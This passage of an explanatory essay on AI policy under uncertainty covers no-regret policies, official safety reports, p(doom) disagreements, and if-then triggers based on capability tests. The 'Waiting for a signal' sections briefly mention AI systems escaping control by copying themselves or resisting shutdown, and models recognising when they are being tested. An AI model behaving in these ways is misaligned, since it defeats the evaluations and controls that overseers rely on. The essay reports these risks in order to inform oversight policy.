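The losses in the table are guesses too. If preparation worked badly against AI that is hard to control, so that the loss was 90 instead of 60, the greatest regret from preparing would be 40 and pausing would become the cautious choice. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

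Narayanan and Kapoor favour "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of accidents and more technical expertise in government. People with very different estimates of the risk could support these. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that other policies require choosing between views of AI. Promoting open models would spread defensive tools and competition if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. This gives more weight to the first possibility, so they can't justify it only by arguing that it works under both.

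### How official reports describe the risk

The governments that commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* wanted institutions to be able to act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench bad policies if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Yet its executive summary gives no probability that people will lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities needed for this but are improving in relevant areas, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remain uncertain.

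They use numbers more readily for things people can measure, such as the share of software vulnerabilities that an AI agent found in one competition (77%). For progress up to 2030, they use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They call a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration "plausible". The summary doesn't tie that word to a percentage, whereas the IPCC does so for "likely".

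Where experts disagree, the writers usually describe the competing views and sometimes explain why they differ. For example, some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. That explanation is more useful to an official than just knowing that economists disagree, because she can watch for evidence about which assumption is correct.

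The contributors' differing views help explain the caution. The writing group included both Kapoor and David Duvenaud, whose p(doom) was 85% in 2025, and the senior advisers included both Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton. All of them could accept the word "uncertain", but it covers everything from LeCun's 0.01% to Duvenaud's 85%, so a government can't tell from it even whether the $4 billion reporting scheme is worth its cost.

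By August, another group of scientists was using stronger language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It gives no probability for this either, so officials can't tell how much of the change in language over six months reflects greater risk and how much is only word choice.

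### Waiting for a signal

The Singapore document also recommends tracking the abilities an AI system would need to escape control, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. Governments can decide in advance how they will respond if a system shows these abilities, which policy researchers call an if-then commitment. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* argues more generally for planning to learn from experience instead of settling a policy once.

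The American government has begun to act on the capabilities of AI models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because officials had asked for time to assess it. The company released it to the public on 9 July. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% could both support such a delay, because the reason for it was a capability that testers could look for in the model.

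Someone still has to decide where to set the trigger, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to tell when AI would be likely enough to undermine control that precautions should be mandatory. The trigger also has to leave a margin for progress between tests. They report that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose the danger began with tasks that take a person ten hours, and officials tested models every six months. Task length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, between tests, so officials would need to act once models could complete tasks of about five and a half hours. If the doubling time fell to four months, they would need to act at three and a half hours. Even that margin assumes the results reflect what models can do, and models increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

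Narayanan and Kapoor now want early warnings of this kind themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and institutions change than by what it can do. They criticise both AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and opponents who treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They see aligning AI with human intentions as one defence among many, and resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected.

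They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers as soon as 2027, so if either group is badly wrong, the results should soon show it.

In response to the same development, Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). Congress could link such a wait to a published test, so that people who disagree about p(doom) would know in advance what happens if the reviewers start accepting the papers.
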